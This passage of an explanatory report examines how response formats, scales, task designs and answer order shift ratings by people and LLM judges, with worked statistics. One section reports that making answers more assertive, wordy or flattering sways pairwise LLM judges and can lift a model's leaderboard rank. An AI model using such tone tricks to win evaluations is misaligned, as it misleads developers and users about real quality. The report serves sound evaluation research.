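An auditor who already has forced answers can estimate β by having raters judge a small sample in both formats. With a sample of 100 outputs, the uncertainty in β alone gives the 30 percent estimate a margin of error of about 7 points. To find the lower end of the range, the auditor also needs the reverse probability, that a rater who answered "harmful" would have accepted "harmless".

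### Picking the wrong LLM judge

Developers usually test an LLM judge by checking how often it agrees with people's forced answers, which can favour the wrong judge. Suppose people forced to choose call 30 percent of the unclear outputs in the opening example harmful. Judge 1 classifies the same outputs as unclear as people do, but calls 70 percent of them harmful when forced to choose. Judge 2 never classifies an output as unclear and calls all of these harmless. If judge 1's forced answers on unclear outputs are unrelated to people's, it agrees with people on 88 percent of all outputs, compared with 94 percent for judge 2. But a developer who wants to block every output that could reasonably count as harmful needs judge 1. If both judges were asked for response sets, judge 1 would block all such outputs, which make up 30 percent of the total, while judge 2 would block only 10 percent of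 the total.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters using nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as deciding whether a summary is fluent or consistent with its source. They selected judges by various measures of agreement, then checked how well those judges estimated how common a property was and how often they agreed with people about which outputs to block. Judges selected with standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31 percent worse than judges selected with response sets.

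The LLMs differed greatly in how they handled unclear items. When they judged the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. On that task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the share of fluent summaries best, but one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, and this choice added 28 percentage points of bias. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a forced-choice measure and the direct test selected the same judge.

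The 31 percent is therefore close to a worst case, and it also depends on an assumption about people. The LLMs answered in both formats, but the existing datasets contained only people's forced answers, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume values of β for people. They took these values from the range they had found for LLMs. If people rarely find both answers reasonable, the loss is smaller. When β was small, comparing the distribution of people's forced answers with the judge's distribution worked almost as well as using response sets, provided the researchers used the right measure. The difference became substantial when β for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

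A developer can avoid most of the loss without collecting response sets for every item. In these tests, 100 items with answers in both formats were enough to select judges almost as good as those selected with complete response sets. Collecting fewer response sets also limits the extra effort that marking every reasonable answer may take.

### How much 3,000 labels are worth

A harm rate can also change when the answer options stay the same but the task around them changes. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven LLMs label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They used 12 task designs, made by combining three choices:

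- one request for both labels, with either offensive language or hate speech first, or a separate request for each
- one tweet at a time or six together
- labels alone or labels with a confidence score from 0 to 100 percent

In every design, people judged whether each label applied, so the experiment can't show whether scores, intervals or pairwise choices are better. The request for confidence was the only change to the response format itself.

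Each model labelled every tweet three times with each design. Repeated runs of the same model and design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91. When the design changed, the median kappa fell to 0.76. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent across the 84 combinations of model and design. A researcher who repeated only one combination would have found stable labels and missed this variation.

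The design effect is the total variance of an estimate divided by the variance that sampling alone would give. For each source of variance, the table shows the standard deviation in percentage points, then the design effect when that source and all those above it are included.

| Source | Offensive language, standard deviation | Design effect so far | Hate speech, standard deviation | Design effect so far |
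|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 57.7 | 5.72 | 45.5 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 76.7 | 6.93 | 110.6 |

For offensive language, the rounded figures give

(0.75² + 0.36² + 5.60² + 3.25²) / 0.75² ≈ 76

Dividing the number of tweets by the design effect gives the size of a sample that would be equally precise if sampling were the only source of error. By this measure, the 3,000 tweets are equivalent to about 39 for offensive language and 27 for hate speech. For offensive language, the 95 percent margin of error is 12.8 points when it includes every source of error, compared with 1.5 points for sampling alone.

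Labelling more tweets would barely reduce the total error. With 30,000 tweets, the total standard deviation for offensive language would still be about 6.5 points, but the design effect would rise to about 750 because the sampling error would be so small. A design effect therefore describes one study at one sample size and is not a fixed property of a form.

Dividing the same work among several task designs helps much more. If a researcher picks four designs at random and uses each for 750 tweets, the sampling error stays the same, but the standard deviation due to task design falls from 5.6 to 2.8 points. Using several models reduces the error from model choice in the same way. Design and model choice distort comparisons between systems less than absolute rates, because a shift that affects every system equally cancels out, though an auditor would have to check that the shift is equal.

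### People compared with LLMs

Reiter and colleagues also calculated design effects for human annotators, using 44,900 existing ratings of the same tweets from the experiment with five versions of an annotation form. The design effects were between 13 and 15, which gives 3,000 tweets an effective sample size of about 200 to 230.

Some of this variation probably comes from differences between annotators, because a separate group of about 180 people used each version. If the rate at which individuals call tweets offensive has a standard deviation of 20 points, the group averages would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The measured standard deviations were 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech, so chance could account for between a fifth and a third of the variance. The form would still matter, but its own design effect would be somewhat smaller.

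The LLM figures of 77 and 111 exaggerate the contrast with people because they include the choice between seven models. Some LLM designs also asked for confidence, which the human versions never did. Among the six LLM designs that didn't ask for it, the standard deviation due to task design was 1.4 times the human figure for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech. This comparison is still rough because people and LLMs did not see the same set of versions.

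Developers can't use a pilot with people to predict how a format change will affect an LLM judge. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the share that LLMs called offensive by 2.7 points. The same change can also affect LLMs differently. Showing six tweets at once increased hate speech labels in three models and reduced them in four.

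### Asking a judge how sure it is

Asking LLMs to report their confidence changed how they labeled the tweets. On average, the share labeled offensive rose by 2.3 percentage points and the share labeled hateful fell by 1.0 point. Nobody has shown that people labeling these tweets react the same way.

The confidence scores were poor guides to whether people would agree with a label. Stated confidence differed from the actual rate of agreement with an individual annotator by an average of 22 points for offensive language and 16 for hate speech. It differed by only 5 to 6 points from the rate of agreement with the same model's labels under another design. A model could do equally well by giving every tweet the same confidence, so this smaller difference does not show that confidence reveals which labels depend on the design. The scores also depended on the layout, since showing six tweets together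 lowered average confidence about offensive language by 6.6 points.

Developers can get a distribution from many LLM judges without adding a question. Before such a judge outputs a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and the usual method keeps only the most likely one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that using the mean of the distribution consistently worked better than using the most likely score. Suppose a judge assigns one answer a 40 percent probability of a 4, 35 percent of a 5 and 25 percent of a 6. It assigns another answer a 45 percent probability of a 4, 40 percent of a 3 and 15 percent of a 2. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the means are 4.85 and 3.30. Asking a person for a distribution takes extra rating time, while this method doesn't, but the developer needs access to the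 model's probabilities.

### The same judge on different scales

Two experiments varied the answer scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could use fractions, so all three scales allowed equally fine answers. Agreement between the students' and the LLMs' average scores (intraclass correlation) was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

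The study recommends 0–5, but its lead over 0–100 is small. With 150 items, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Student and LLM ratings differed by an average of 11.1 percent of the scale's length on 0–5 and 11.5 percent on 0–100. The 0–10 scale did worst overall but had the best agreement on MT-Bench, a set of answers to open-ended questions. The students' averages were about equally reliable on all three scales (0.94 to 0.96), so these results don't support changing the scale for human raters.

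The type of task mattered more than the scale. When the same LLM scored the same items on all three scales, the average agreement between its scores was 0.949 for toxic statements but 0.740 for the open-ended answers in MT-Bench. Halving an open-ended answer's score out of 10 therefore doesn't reliably give the score it would have received out of 5.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found a larger effect with one unusual scale. Ten recent LLMs rated about 500 sentences for toxicity and another 500 for sentiment on scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. The researchers converted all the scores to a 1–7 range and compared them with people's average ratings. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points.

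Most of this came from the scale that ran from −3 to 3, on which judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges took 0 to mean "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, which converts to 1, while a score of 0 converts to 4. This mistake on about one sentence in ten would be enough to explain the average shift. Prompts that defined each point reduced the problem. Among the other scales, switching from one to another moved a judge's average toxicity score by only 0.07 points on average.

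Judges' ratings on the finer scales (0 to 1 and 0 to 100) were somewhat closer to people's ratings than those on the two seven-point scales. This is weak evidence for finer steps, because the troublesome scale is one of the seven-point scales. People rated only on the 1–7 scale, so the experiment can't show whether they would misread a zero in the same way.

The scale also affected which LLM ranked best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three judges of sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale. The judges were nearly equal in accuracy, so small changes could reorder them. Averaging three different models helped more than searching for the best model, reducing the deviation from people's ratings by 35 to 37 percent.

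The researchers found that judges giving right-or-wrong verdicts on 600 answers to difficult questions were 96.5 percent accurate on average, which corresponds to 21 errors per judge. With a short prompt, 81 percent of the errors were wrong answers marked correct, compared with 52 percent with a detailed prompt. A judge making 21 errors with the short prompt would therefore pass about 17 wrong answers and fail about 4 correct ones, making the reported pass rate 2.2 percentage points too high. With the detailed prompt, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. An audit that reports only the judge's accuracy would miss this difference.

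### Pairwise judges and irrelevant features

Pairwise choices can make an LLM judge much easier to mislead. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then told another model to make the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts or correcting any mistakes. The judge preferred the rewritten answer in about 35 percent of cases when it chose between the two, but in only 9 percent when it scored each answer separately. The results were similar for all three kinds of rewriting and all four judges, which were open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

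A low rate of reversals doesn't by itself make scoring more valid, because a judge who gave every answer a 5 would never reverse a preference. On pairs of equally good answers, the scoring format produced ties 85 to 93 percent of the time, so it might also miss small but real differences.

A second test answers much of this objection. Tripathi and colleagues used prompts with three formatting instructions that a program could check, and paired an answer that followed all three with one that broke at least one. Pairwise choices and separate scores both usually favored the better answer, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise choices became much less accurate, particularly when that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed. On this task, tone affected separate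 scores less than pairwise choices, and the scores still reflected the real faults.

This weakness can change a leaderboard. The researchers rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models to sound more assertive, then recalculated the rankings. The models rose considerably under pairwise judging but much less under separate scoring. A developer could therefore improve a model's position by changing only its tone.

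People might not react as the LLM judges did. In the pairwise format, the LLM judges called equal answers a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time, so they had to choose on some other basis, often tone. But the professional translators in Song and colleagues' experiment recorded more ties when they saw two translations together than when they judged each separately. Seeing two answers together can help people notice that the more confident one contains nothing new, but it can also draw their attention to tone, as it drew some of Bansal and colleagues' raters to the less boring answer. Testing how people react would require rewriting answers in the same way and randomly assigning people to score them or choose between them.

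The order of the answers causes another error in pairwise judging. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had LLMs judge every pair in both orders (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*). When all six answers came from one model and were similar in quality, even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave inconsistent verdicts in nearly a quarter of cases.

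This can bias a reported win rate. Suppose two systems are equally good, a judge is consistent on 75 percent of pairs, and it picks whichever answer comes first on the other 25 percent. The system that always comes first wins

0.375 + 0.25 = 62.5 percent

of the comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders brings the result back to 50 percent. Real inconsistency is partly random, so the bias would usually be smaller.

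People were no more consistent than the LLMs in this study. Their verdicts were inconsistent for about a third of pairs on complex tasks, although they spent an average of 10.4 minutes on each comparison of similar answers. When the LLMs first wrote their own criteria for a question, their inconsistency fell by 16 percent. However, consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

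### Experts' ranges in estimates of AI harm

Audits of outputs describe what a system has already done, but estimating future harm, such as the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, requires people to judge events that nobody has observed yet. The response format affects the size of these estimates.

Suppose experts break a risk into three quantities and give a median and a 90 percent range for each:

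- 100 attempted attacks a year, with a range from 50 to 200
- a 2 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, with a range from 1 to 4 percent
- $1 million of damage per success, with a range from $0.5 million to $2 million

Multiplying the medians gives $2 million of damage a year. To include the uncertainty, an analyst can assume that the quantities are independent and that their logarithms are normally distributed. The yearly damage then has a 90 percent range from $0.6 million to $6.6 million and a mean of $2.6 million. The mean is higher than the median because the damage can be much further above $2 million than below it.

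If the experts' ranges are as overprecise as most in the laboratory experiments and contain the truth only half the time, the same answers imply much more uncertainty.

| | Ranges taken as 90% | Ranges taken as 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Median damage per year | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Mean damage per year | $2.6 million | $9.8 million |
| 90% range | $0.6 to $6.6 million | $0.1 to $37 million |
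| Chance of more than $10 million | 1.4% | 18% |

Overprecision therefore makes the expected harm look too small as well as too certain, even when every median is correct. If the experts gave only best guesses, the analyst could not calculate the mean or the chance of a very bad year from them.

When experts disagree, the estimate depends on how their answers are combined. If three experts put the chance of a successful attack at 0.5, 2 and 8 percent, the median is 2 percent and the average is 3.5 percent. Using the average instead of the median raises the estimated damage by 75 percent. The method matters less when experts agree, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right if they all relied on the same few cases. An expert's errors can also be linked across questions. If an expert who underestimates the number of attacks also underestimates their success and cost, the three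 errors compound, and the range for total damage should be wider than the calculation with independent quantities suggests.
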